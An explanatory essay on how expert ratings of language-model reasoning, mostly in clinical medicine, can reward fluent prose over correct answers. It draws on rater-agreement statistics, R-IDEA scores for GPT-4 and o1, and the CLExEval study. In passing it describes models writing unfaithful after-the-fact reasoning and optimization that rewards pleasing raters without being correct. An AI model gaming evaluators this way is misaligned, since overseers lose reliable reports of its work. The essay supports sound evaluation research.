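# Expert ratings of AI reasoning and how they can mislead

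## What experts rate and what a rating can show

Expert rating is one of the main ways to evaluate AI systems that answer in prose. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, answers a question in medicine, law or mathematics, usually with its reasoning. Doctors, lawyers or mathematicians then rate the answer. They may use a rubric (a written list of criteria with points) or a general scale, or pick the better of two answers. Developers use these ratings to compare and train models, so it matters what the ratings measure.

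An invented case shows how much there is to score in even a short answer. A 58-year-old man arrives at hospital with sudden, severe chest pain that goes through to his back. His blood pressure is 30 mmHg lower in the left arm than in the right. His electrocardiogram (ECG) has the raised "ST segments" typical of a heart attack, and his chest X-ray looks normal. A model gives this opinion:

> The ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF localises the injury to the inferior wall, most often the territory of the right coronary artery. The radiation to the back raises the possibility of aortic dissection, but the normal chest X-ray excludes it. The difference between the arms probably reflects long-standing arterial disease. The most likely diagnosis is acute inferior myocardial infarction. I recommend starting anticoagulation, arranging urgent angiography, and checking for right ventricular involvement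 before giving nitrates.

The answer reads like a cardiologist's note, but the diagnosis is wrong. The man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The tear has reached the mouth of a coronary artery, so his ECG looks like that of an ordinary heart attack. The anticoagulant could kill him. The error is in half a sentence, which treats a normal chest X-ray as ruling out dissection when it does not.

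A rater who scores this note could be judging any of five things. One is the answer, which is wrong. Another is the correctness of the steps, which varies: the ECG reading is true and the X-ray inference is false. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the quality of steps into four criteria: whether a step fits the facts given (groundedness), is free of error (validity), comes after its premises (coherence) and helps to reach the right answer (utility). The note is grounded and coherent throughout, but the X-ray inference, the one step that matters, fails on validity.

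Expert style is also a separate matter. It includes the order of the argument, the vocabulary, the rival diagnosis raised and dismissed, and the caveat about nitrates. The explanation has all of these features even though its diagnosis is wrong, and it would still have them if the diagnosis were right. Researchers who study explanations call the effect on the reader plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

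Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The model may have gone straight from raised ST segments to "heart attack" and then written the X-ray sentence to fit that conclusion. Nobody can tell by reading whether this happened. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people should not judge faithfulness, because their judgments measure plausibility. The usual test is to change or delete a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed steps one at a time from a model's reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only about a tenth of the steps changed the answer when removed. That figure probably understates how much the steps matter,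 since the remaining text may repeat what a deleted step said.

Usefulness depends on what the reader does next. A tired junior doctor might follow the note and order the anticoagulant. A cardiologist might notice the bad inference in the X-ray clause, and would then have learned more from this wrong answer than from a bare "heart attack". An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, though the highlights never reflect how the model works.

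### Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

Outcome grading scores only the final answer, such as a diagnosis or a number, while process grading scores the reasoning that leads to it. Outcome grading takes little effort, is repeatable, and depends little on the grader's taste, so evaluators needed reasons to also grade the process.

Right answers can rest on bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the problems each model got right, 19.8% of the first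 model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Those models are old, so the size of the gap is not evidence about current ones, but the result shows that two systems can get similar scores on final answers and still differ in how often their steps are faulty.

Harder problems leave more room for invalid reasoning behind correct answers, which reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics in a benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier cite. The annotation scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels a correct answer a "lucky guess" if its reasoning is wrong or irrelevant.

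A similar worry arises in medicine. Jiang and colleagues review evidence that success on examination questions only weakly predicts success on real clinical cases, and that model rankings can change when the cases come from health records. They also describe a test of 21 models on 29 standardised cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis, so a grader who looked only at the end of each case would have missed that they did worst at the early step of listing possible diagnoses and tended to settle on one too soon.

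The other reason to grade the process is that some fields have no answer key. A legal brief's success also depends on the facts, the judge and how clearly the law favours its side, so a weak brief can beat a strong one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *JUDGMENTBENCH* that case outcomes are a poor measure of a brief's quality. Treatment decisions in medicine often lack an answer key too, since more than one plan may be defensible. In such cases, evaluators may have only a judgement about the quality of the work to go on.

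"Process grading" covers two different activities. The grader may check whether each step is true or follows from what came before, or may judge the overall quality of the reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) prefer mechanical checks of the steps, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, wherever a field allows them. They accept rubric-based judging as a fallback but want researchers to treat it as weaker evidence.

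Careful designs try to separate the two. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, give factual accuracy, the reasoning process and communication separate scales from 1 to 5, and state that a score is not evidence of how the model works internally. They have not yet tested whether raters can use the scales consistently. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), which covers explanations of chess moves, tells the judge to ignore whether the chess is correct when scoring fluency. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a physician compared the reasoning of two models on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, so a preference could not come from the diagnosis.

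### How far raters agree

Uesato and colleagues had two raters check each solution, and their 19.8% is an average. The figure was 7.9% when an error counted only if both raters marked it, and 31.7% when one rater's mark was enough. The raters disagreed about which reasoning was faulty even though the problems were school arithmetic and they had the reference solution. Studies of expert ratings therefore report rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same score to the same work.

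The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two doctors, A and B, each read 100 explanations and mark every one "sound" or "unsound":

| | B: sound | B: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| A: unsound | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

They agree on 44 + 40 = 84 explanations, or 84%. Some of that would have happened anyway. If A had marked half of the explanations "sound" at random and B 54% of them, both would have said "sound" on 0.50 × 0.54 = 27% and "unsound" on 0.50 × 0.46 = 23%, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

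kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. A and B disagree on 16% of the explanations, about a third of the 50% expected if they marked at random.

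A value of 0.68 is usually labelled "substantial" agreement, but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of shoulder injuries that uses these labels, acknowledges that the cut-offs are arbitrary. One unusual rater can change kappa a lot. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces with an average kappa of 0.45. Without one obstetrician, who calls far more traces abnormal than the others do, the average is 0.75. Kappa can also be close to zero when raters give nearly every item the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists agreed on 84.7% of their judgements about whether human reviewers' comments were correct, but their kappa was 0.12.

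For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variation in the scores by source:

ICC = variance between pieces of work / (variance between pieces of work + variance between raters + error)

If the variance between explanations is 3, and rater habits and error add 0.5 each, the ICC is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. If the same raters then score more uniform explanations from a single strong model, with a variance of only 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.33, although the raters are as careful as before. An ICC therefore depends on both the raters and the work they rate. Koo and Li proposed calling an ICC below 0.5 "poor" and one above 0.9 "excellent", and *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies these bands to measurements of arm movement.

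Published values for judgements of reasoning and advice cover most of that range. Jiang and colleagues' review gives ICCs of 0.53 to 0.64 for IDEA, an instrument that scores the reasoning in doctors' notes, and 0.84 for its revised version. At the low end, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an overall ICC of 0.269 for three experts rating AI responses about mental health, so only about 27% of the variation came from real differences between the responses. Where one expert scored high, others regularly scored low. They disagreed because they held different clinical views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress, not because they were careless. Averaging over many raters reduces random error, but an average of these experts' scores would hide their dispute without resolving it.

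### Agreement without correctness

Nothing so far bears on whether doctors A and B were right. Suppose that half of the 100 explanations lead to the correct diagnosis, and that half are fluent and half are clumsy. Here are the same ratings, with those facts alongside:

| Verdict | Explanations | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 44 | 22 | 22 | 42 | 2 |
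| Only A says sound | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B says sound | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Both say unsound | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 50 explanations that A called sound, 25 had the right diagnosis, as did 27 of the 54 that B called sound. For both doctors, the kappa between verdicts and correctness is zero, meaning the verdicts matched correctness no more often than chance would predict. The kappa between verdicts and fluency is 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B. The two doctors agreed with each other because both responded to the prose, and their kappa of 0.68 would have looked respectable in a published study.

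Agreement between raters does not make a score valid, meaning that it measures what people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of tests for language models, explains that a valid measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing and only with those. A score for sound reasoning should therefore rise with correctness and not with polish alone. The doctors' scores fail both tests. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that annotators in education research can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. Yang and colleagues raise the same problem in law and essay marking, where raters may converge on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

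Language models that act as raters can have the same problem. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), three models classified 55 research papers, and some of the quotations they gave to support their verdicts could not be found in the papers. Some of the agreement between the models had no demonstrable basis in the papers, although the verdicts may still have been right.

The statistical term "true score" is easy to mistake for a measure of correctness. Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus error, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in true scores. A true score is the average a piece of work would get if the rating were repeated endlessly. If every rater in the pool is swayed by fluent prose, a fluent wrong answer has a high true score.

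When raters often disagree about whether a step is valid, a single rating is an unreliable measure of correctness, because at least one rater is wrong in each disagreement. High agreement solves that problem, but the raters may be agreeing about something other than correctness. To check, a study needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a confirmed diagnosis, a checked proof or an error that the researchers planted.

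### The case against expert ratings and the case for them

Critics of expert ratings make three charges that are easy to run together, and evidence for one may not support another.

The simplest explanation for misleading ratings is that raters cannot see the errors. If so, wrong answers should score about as well as right ones, and a reference answer, more time or a specialist from the right field should fix the problem. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a result of this kind in digital circuit design, where 68% of judgements labelled an incorrect answer correct. The judges were students, so the figure shows how persuasive a plausible explanation can be to learners, but not to experts. *CLExEval* (2026) comes closer to testing experts, as it draws on 5,600 expert annotations and concludes that fluent clinical explanations can stay persuasive as diagnostic precision falls.

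A milder criticism is that experts notice errors but also reward style. If so, correct answers would score higher on average, but polish would still earn extra points among equally correct answers. Yang and colleagues describe one mechanism, the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. Giving raters a reference answer would not fix this, because they already know which answers are right. Comparing ratings of equally correct answers that differ in style can detect it.

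Expert ratings may also rank answers well at first but stop doing so once developers select or train models to score highly on them, because this also rewards anything that pleases raters without being correct. Someone who believes this can accept every study in which expert scores track correctness and still object to using those scores as a training target.

The opposing view to all three is that experts share a real standard and apply it. They spend years marking trainees' work and having their own work marked, and when asked, they put correctness ahead of polish. For *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians who had read case analyses by doctors and by models. The physicians noticed that the models were more polite and more elaborate, but said the correctness of the diagnosis decided their judgment. Scores for diagnostic correctness and soundness of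 reasoning correlated at 0.76. A halo effect could also produce that correlation, because the same people gave both scores, but the researchers had first rewritten the analyses in a uniform style, which left the raters less polish to reward.

A study of legal work offers support that does not depend on an answer key. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal work at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. Attorneys then picked the better of two pieces, and their choices closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. This shows that the attorneys shared a standard and could recognise the differences the researchers built in, but not that they would catch a subtle legal mistake in a polished memo.

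A further defence is that good form is partly evidence of good thought. A writer has to know what depends on what to put a premise before the step that needs it, and a student has to know two diseases to name the one finding that separates them. An examiner who gives credit for a well-ordered answer is therefore using a signal that has been hard to fake. Clear steps also make mistakes easier to find, as the X-ray clause did in the note about the chest pain.

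How well good prose indicates a correct answer depends on who wrote the answers. Suppose half the answers in a batch are correct, and 80% of the correct answers read well, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the batch is correct and well written, and 20% is wrong and well written, so a rater who judges only the prose should give a well-written answer a 67% chance of being correct. If 95% of answers read well whether they are correct or wrong, that chance is only 50%. Answers from medical students may resemble the first batch. *Critique of impure reason*, a review, points out that language models can convincingly imitate the manner of expert answers. The better they do this in correct and wrong answers alike, the more a rater has to rely on checking the content.

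## Clinical write-ups scored for their reasoning

Teaching hospitals already had scales for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes, and researchers borrowed one to test language models. Schaye, Miller and colleagues built that scale, the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), so that supervisors could give trainees feedback on their admission notes (*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, 2021). A note can earn up to 10 points, and a score of 6 or more counts as high quality.

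| Part of the note | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms or a unifying concept | 0–4 |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses) | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if both are explicit | 0–2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 0–2 |
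| Explanation of alternatives | The same, for at least one alternative diagnosis | 0–2 |

Every criterion on the scale concerns whether signs of reasoning are present in the note, not whether the reasoning is accurate, because Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full records when they developed it. They expected supervisors to judge both in practice, so a study that uses the scale alone does not assess accuracy.

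If the first section's note about the man with chest pain opened with a sentence giving his risk factors, his complaint, its sudden onset and the phrase "acute coronary syndrome", that sentence would earn 4 points. Ranking a heart attack first and naming aortic dissection as an alternative would earn 2 more, and citing the raised ST segments would earn at least 1. The false claim that a normal chest X-ray excludes dissection could kill the patient, but it would also earn at least 1 point because it cites an objective finding about an alternative diagnosis. The note would score at least 8 in total.

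Raters find the scale easy to apply consistently. Three of its designers scored the same 50 notes, with an ICC of 0.84. Schaye and colleagues suggest that the last three parts may be easier to rate without knowing the case. They had not yet compared the scores with any other measure of the trainees' ability.

In 252 real admission notes, trainees averaged 5.75 points. They did worst on explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2. Anyone who reliably argues in writing against a second diagnosis can therefore gain points that busy doctors miss.

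### GPT-4 and 39 doctors

Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*, used R-IDEA to compare doctors with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. They recruited 21 attending physicians, who are fully trained, and 18 residents, who are still training in a specialty. Mitchell (2024), in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, the hospital's own account, describes the procedure. Each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, from the triage information to the test results, and at each stage wrote out and justified a differential diagnosis. GPT-4 received the same instructions and did all 20 cases. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, summarised the results:

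| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8–10 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest scores and made the fewest errors, but the counts behind the percentages are small. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) lists 80 R-IDEA scores for GPT-4, 80 for attendings and 72 for residents from this study, which would make 11, 10 and 2 responses with incorrect reasoning. Each resident wrote four responses, so the same resident could have made both errors. Mitchell reports that the difference between GPT-4 and the residents was statistically significant, but the ranking of the three groups should not carry much weight. Still, nothing in these results suggests that higher R-IDEA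 scores went with fewer errors, and the model and the doctors were about equally good at finding the right diagnosis.

Daniel Restrepo, one of the researchers, told the student reporters Taukolo and Zhang that the scale "rewards verbosity", while doctors skip instructions and cut corners (*Beth Israel Researchers Find ChatGPT Outperformed Physicians in Some Clinical Reasoning Metrics*). A longer answer has more chances both to earn points and to contain mistakes, which would explain why GPT-4 had the most points and the most mistakes. Cabral's example of a mistake was that GPT-4 recommended a pregnancy test for a 74-year-old woman with abdominal pain, and R-IDEA does not deduct points for an extra test like that.

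Restrepo's remark about corners also implies that a low score may show only that a doctor did not write something down. The residents' median of 8 is well above the average of 5.75 for trainees' real notes. The hospitals, cases and raters differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that doctors write more when asked to justify themselves.

GPT-4 does not always score near full marks on the scale. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, its median was 7.5 and the residents' was 7.0. A version the researchers trained further reached 8.5.

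### Six experiments with a later model

Brodeur and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested OpenAI's o1 series, models from 2024 that work through a problem before answering. Most of their experiments used an early version, o1-preview. Its lead over doctors varied a great deal across the several kinds of measure they used.

| Cases | What graders measured | Model | Doctors |
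|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 simulated cases | Perfect R-IDEA scores | 78 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| 18 of the same cases, at triage | Share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed | Median 0.92 | No significant difference |
| 5 "Grey Matters" management cases | Points on a rubric | Median 89% | Median 34% |
| 6 "Landmark" diagnostic cases | Points on a rubric | Median 97% | Median 74% |
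| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Exact or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| The same patients, at admission | The same | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

Nearly all of o1-preview's answers received a perfect R-IDEA score, so the scale cannot distinguish the model from a better one, or its sound answers from its unsound ones. The two physicians who graded the 80 answers agreed on 79 of them, with a kappa of 0.89. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the prompt, which asked for the things that R-IDEA scores: a summary of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification.

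The "cannot-miss" measure, taken from the same cases, counts how many of the dangerous diagnoses on a prepared list a doctor or model mentions when given only the triage information. On this measure, o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents, though each group supplied only 16 to 18 responses, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected. The large difference between the model and the doctors was therefore in R-IDEA scores, which rate documentation, and not in the measure closest to patient safety. These were the only two outcomes for these cases, so there is no o1-preview figure to compare with GPT-4's 13.8% of responses with incorrect reasoning.

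The Grey Matters cases produced the most quoted result. They are five patient descriptions, based on real cases, followed by questions about what to do next. A group of 25 physicians had developed the scoring rubrics by consensus for an earlier study. Two physicians graded o1-preview's answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. In the earlier study, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, and GPT-4 alone had 42%. With scores adjusted for differences between cases, o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5).

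The Landmark cases had a more restrictive answer form, which required three possible diagnoses, findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and three next steps. The cases have never been released publicly, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The model's adjusted lead over doctors with conventional resources was 20.2 points, but with only six cases and one model response to each, the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9.

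### Points for a long list

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Li (2026) argues that the 89% and 34% scores mostly measure how much each side wrote. One Grey Matters question asks how to investigate involuntary weight loss. Its rubric gives 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns 1 point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. A question on antibiotics gives zero for clinically wrong choices, but Li says most of the example rubric only adds points.

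An invented case shows how such a rubric can rank the worse of two plans higher. A 66-year-old woman has weight loss, iron-deficiency anaemia and a change in bowel habit. The main worry is bowel cancer, and a colonoscopy is the best way to look for it. A doctor orders three tests, including a colonoscopy, while a model lists 24 tests but omits the colonoscopy.

| Rubric item, 1 point each | Three-test plan | 24-test list |
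|---|---|---|
| Blood count and iron studies | 1 | 1 |
| Colonoscopy | 1 | 0 |
| CT of abdomen and pelvis | 1 | 1 |
| Kidney and liver tests | 0 | 1 |
| Thyroid function | 0 | 1 |
| HIV test | 0 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | 0 | 1 |
| Inflammatory markers | 0 | 1 |
| Screening for depression | 0 | 1 |
| Question about access to food | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 9 |

The list scores 90% and the doctor's plan 30%, although the list omits the colonoscopy, the test that matters most. The 15 tests on the list that are not on the rubric don't affect its score. If the rubric deducted half a point for each of them, the list would fall from 9 points to 1.5, and the doctor's plan would win with 3. The doctor's plan would also win, by 10 points to 9, if the colonoscopy were worth 8 points.

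If the rubric is meant to measure judgement, it has to record what a doctor was right to leave out as well as what the doctor missed. A defender of the original rubric could argue that the low scores reflect real omissions, because experts put every item there for a reason. Weight loss has many causes, and a doctor who skips the thyroid test may miss one.

Li's best-known example comes from a different experiment. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and, for most of them, also asked which tests it would order next. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model listed more than 30 tests. The list included a bone marrow biopsy, tests for several infections carried by animals or ticks, and consultations with four kinds of specialist. Two physicians rated the plan "helpful",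 the second-highest rating.

The example shows that graders did not penalise excess, but it is less damaging than it first appears. Graders gave each test plan a single score from 0 to 2 and did not add points for each test. The preprint shows that the model named Crohn's disease as the most likely diagnosis and proposed the biopsy only if other findings suggested leukaemia. The long list also did not get full marks. For another patient, o1-preview proposed 20 tests but left out the key one, a blood ammonia level, and the graders gave it zero.

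Length alone does not explain the Grey Matters result either. GPT-4 wrote enough to earn a median of 10 on R-IDEA but scored only 42% on the management cases, eight points more than the doctors with conventional resources. Either o1-preview's answers were much longer than GPT-4's or they contained more of what the experts wanted. Li compares the length of o1-preview's answers with the doctors' but not with GPT-4's.

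Li also argues that the model's lead is small or absent wherever the measure calls for focused judgement, and cites the cannot-miss diagnoses, the Landmark cases and a test of probability estimates. None of these fits the argument well:

- A longer list should include more of the cannot-miss diagnoses, so listing ought to have helped the model there, and it gained no significant advantage.
- On the Landmark cases, a 20-point lead with a wide confidence interval does not amount to a small lead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports the original trial of those cases, in which blinded experts scored GPT-4 alone 16 points above doctors with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).
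- The probability test asked for numbers, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test. In the preprint, o1-preview's average error was smaller than the clinicians' on 11 of 12 estimates. It was still badly wrong on some. After a positive test for urinary infection, where the reference probability was at most 8.3%, its median answer was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%.

Li's complaint about the comparison groups is stronger. In five of the six experiments, the doctors' results came from earlier publications. The doctors had generally faced the same cases as the model, but different people had often graded their answers. If the new graders were more lenient than the old ones, the model would look better than it should in comparison with the doctors. Brodeur and colleagues cannot rule this out by showing that their two graders agreed, because neither had graded the doctors.

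### Emergency patients with a known diagnosis

The emergency-department experiment avoids most of these problems. It compared the full version of o1 with two attending physicians on the same real patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the two physicians each gave a differential diagnosis based on the information available at each of three points: triage, the assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

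The researchers then removed nearly all the reasoning style. Software extracted the names of the diagnoses, a language model spelled out abbreviations, and each answer became a ranked list of at most five diagnoses. An emergency doctor compared 100 of the lists with the originals and found that the process had garbled one. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, using reference answers they had worked out from each patient's whole medical record, including later visits. This was outcome grading, so the quality of an explanation could not affect the grade. When asked to guess whether the author was a person or a model, one physician answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

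At triage, o1 led the two physicians by about 12 and 17 percentage points. At admission, it led one by about 3 points and the other by about 12. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. Even though the graders knew the diagnosis, they gave the same score to only 54% of the answers (kappa 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion.

Li describes the measure as the share of patients for whom the right diagnosis was at the top of the list. But an exact or very close diagnosis counted anywhere in the list, so longer lists had an advantage. The limit of five stopped the model from naming 20 diseases, but a physician who named two still had fewer chances than a model that named five. Scoring only the first diagnosis would remove that advantage. Brodeur and colleagues do report such a score for 101 of the published case conferences, where o1-preview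 beat an earlier group of physicians on its first diagnosis alone as well as on its first ten. By Li's figures from the paper's supplement, the model's first choice was right in 66.3% of those cases and one of its first ten was right in 81.2%, a gain of about 15 points from listing more diagnoses.

Li sees the narrowing gap between triage and admission as further support for the objection, since a list of guesses helps most when little is known. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the information at admission included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan. Reading that opinion would bring everyone's answers closer together, whatever their skill.

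The triage result is hard to explain if the model's whole advantage came from long answers. The gap at triage is also much smaller than the 55-point gap between the medians on the management cases. The two results come from different versions of the model and different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much the rubric added. Choosing a treatment is a separate skill from naming a disease, and none of the six experiments penalized management plans for needless or harmful steps. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, also noted that the emergency task was a second opinion on the diagnosis and involved no real-time decisions or patient care.

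The authors do not appear to have answered Li directly. The closest thing to a reply is Narang's (2026) interview with Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* Rodman said that the model's diagnostic performance was not an artefact of invented or tidied-up cases, because it held up on real clinical data. The emergency experiment supports that claim about diagnosis but does not address the objection to the management rubric. The paper also concedes that the model's gains were not robust on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the Landmark cases.

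### Physiotherapists who missed a "gut feeling"

R-IDEA and the management rubrics favour systematic, comprehensive answers, but experts who rate without such a rubric may mark a model down for the same qualities. Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026), in *Intelligence without intuition*, asked five physiotherapy lecturers in Austria to rate three reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each of five published cases of low-back pain, each model formed a first hypothesis, chose tests, revised the hypothesis when it received the results, and planned treatment.

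The raters scored each answer from 0 to 10 on conceptual reasoning, completeness, correctness, relevance and usefulness. Every median was 8 or 9, meaning "competent" or "proficient" on the scale. The raters judged correctness by their own professional opinion. An urgent referral was almost certainly right for the patient whose cancer was pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. But physiotherapists disagree about how to treat long-standing back pain with no specific cause, so a correctness score there mostly reflects whether the rater would have done the same.

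The raters also answered three open questions, including one about how the model's steps differed from their own. They praised the models' clear structure but called the reasoning "checklist-like" and too close to a textbook. They drew the sharpest contrast over intuition, saying the models lacked the "gut feeling" that comes with experience and did not adjust from moment to moment as a therapist does. They also found little or no empathy.

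Some of these comments describe faults that could lead to a wrong diagnosis, such as models settling on a hypothesis too early, giving too much weight to single tests or contradicting themselves. Knauer and colleagues grouped several such complaints under "intuition", alongside remarks that the models did not think like a physiotherapist. These complaints need to be separated from those remarks, because blaming the sacroiliac joint on weak evidence is an error that someone could check, while reaching the right plan through an orderly list is only a different way of getting there. The models also had difficulty meeting the demand for moment-to-moment adjustment on paper, since they had no patient to watch or question.

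The criticism barely shows in the scores, which were also unreliable. The ICC for the average of all five raters was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, even though that item had the most detailed instructions. Knauer and colleagues attribute this to differences in training and to the lack of consensus about back pain. The narrow range of the scores probably contributed too. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators gave nearly all of GPT-4's reasoning on Spanish medical exam questions close to the maximum score. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.225, but another agreement statistic, which is less affected when most scores are alike, was 0.924. The physiotherapists may therefore have agreed that the answers were good without agreeing on which were better.

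## Explanations that read well when the diagnosis is wrong

R-IDEA, the scale for doctors' notes, has no item for accuracy, so its scores can't show how often a well-written answer is wrong. *CLExEval* scores the diagnosis and the writing separately, so its results can show how strongly the two are correlated.

The researchers chose 40 published reports of rare cases, and clinicians prepared five versions of each. The full version was the original narrative. For Level 0, they deleted only the name of the disease. They also removed the strongest clue to the diagnosis for Level 1 and the two strongest for Level 2. Level 3 was vaguer still and could lack the patient's age, the timing of the symptoms or findings specific to the disease.

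GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model trained for medicine, each worked through all 200 versions. Both are far behind current models. Each had to write out its thinking, including three to five possible diagnoses, and then a final response. Two raters from a panel of two licensed physicians and two senior interns scored each answer on seven dimensions, for a total of 5,600 scores. The whole exercise took about 1,000 hours.

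Scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. These are the averages over all case versions for five of the seven dimensions:

| Dimension | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic precision | 0.713 | 0.654 |
| Differential reasoning | 0.876 | 0.552 |
| Use of evidence | 0.888 | 0.725 |
| Depth of justification | 0.874 | 0.719 |
| Communication | 0.938 | 0.777 |

The models had similar scores for diagnosis but very different scores for everything else in the table. Anyone who saw only the overall averages, 0.867 and 0.699, could easily have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was much better at diagnosis.

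### What the raters knew

With fewer clues, GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses got much worse, but its prose hardly changed. At Level 3 it scored 0.453 for diagnostic precision and 0.881 for communication. Its share of correct diagnoses fell from 95% on the full narratives to 32.5%. Part of that fall has little to do with reasoning, because the full narratives still contained the name of the disease. The failure rates in the paper imply that accuracy had already fallen to 65% at Level 0, where only the name was missing.

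These scores would show that experts are misled only if the raters did not know the correct diagnosis. They almost certainly did, though the paper doesn't say so outright. Clinicians had set the correct diagnosis for every case in advance, and at Level 3, where the main clues were removed, a rater could hardly have scored a diagnosis without knowing the correct one. The scoring was "blinded" in that the researchers had anonymised the outputs.

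There is no sign that good writing led anyone on the panel to mistake a wrong diagnosis for a right one. The rubric defines communication as clarity, coherence and professional presentation, so a clear account of the wrong disease deserves a high communication score. *CLExEval* calls the gap between the two scores an "evaluation illusion", but it reflects the fact that GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers were nearly as well written as its right ones. A reader who didn't know the correct diagnosis would get little warning from the prose, but no human rater in the study was in that position.

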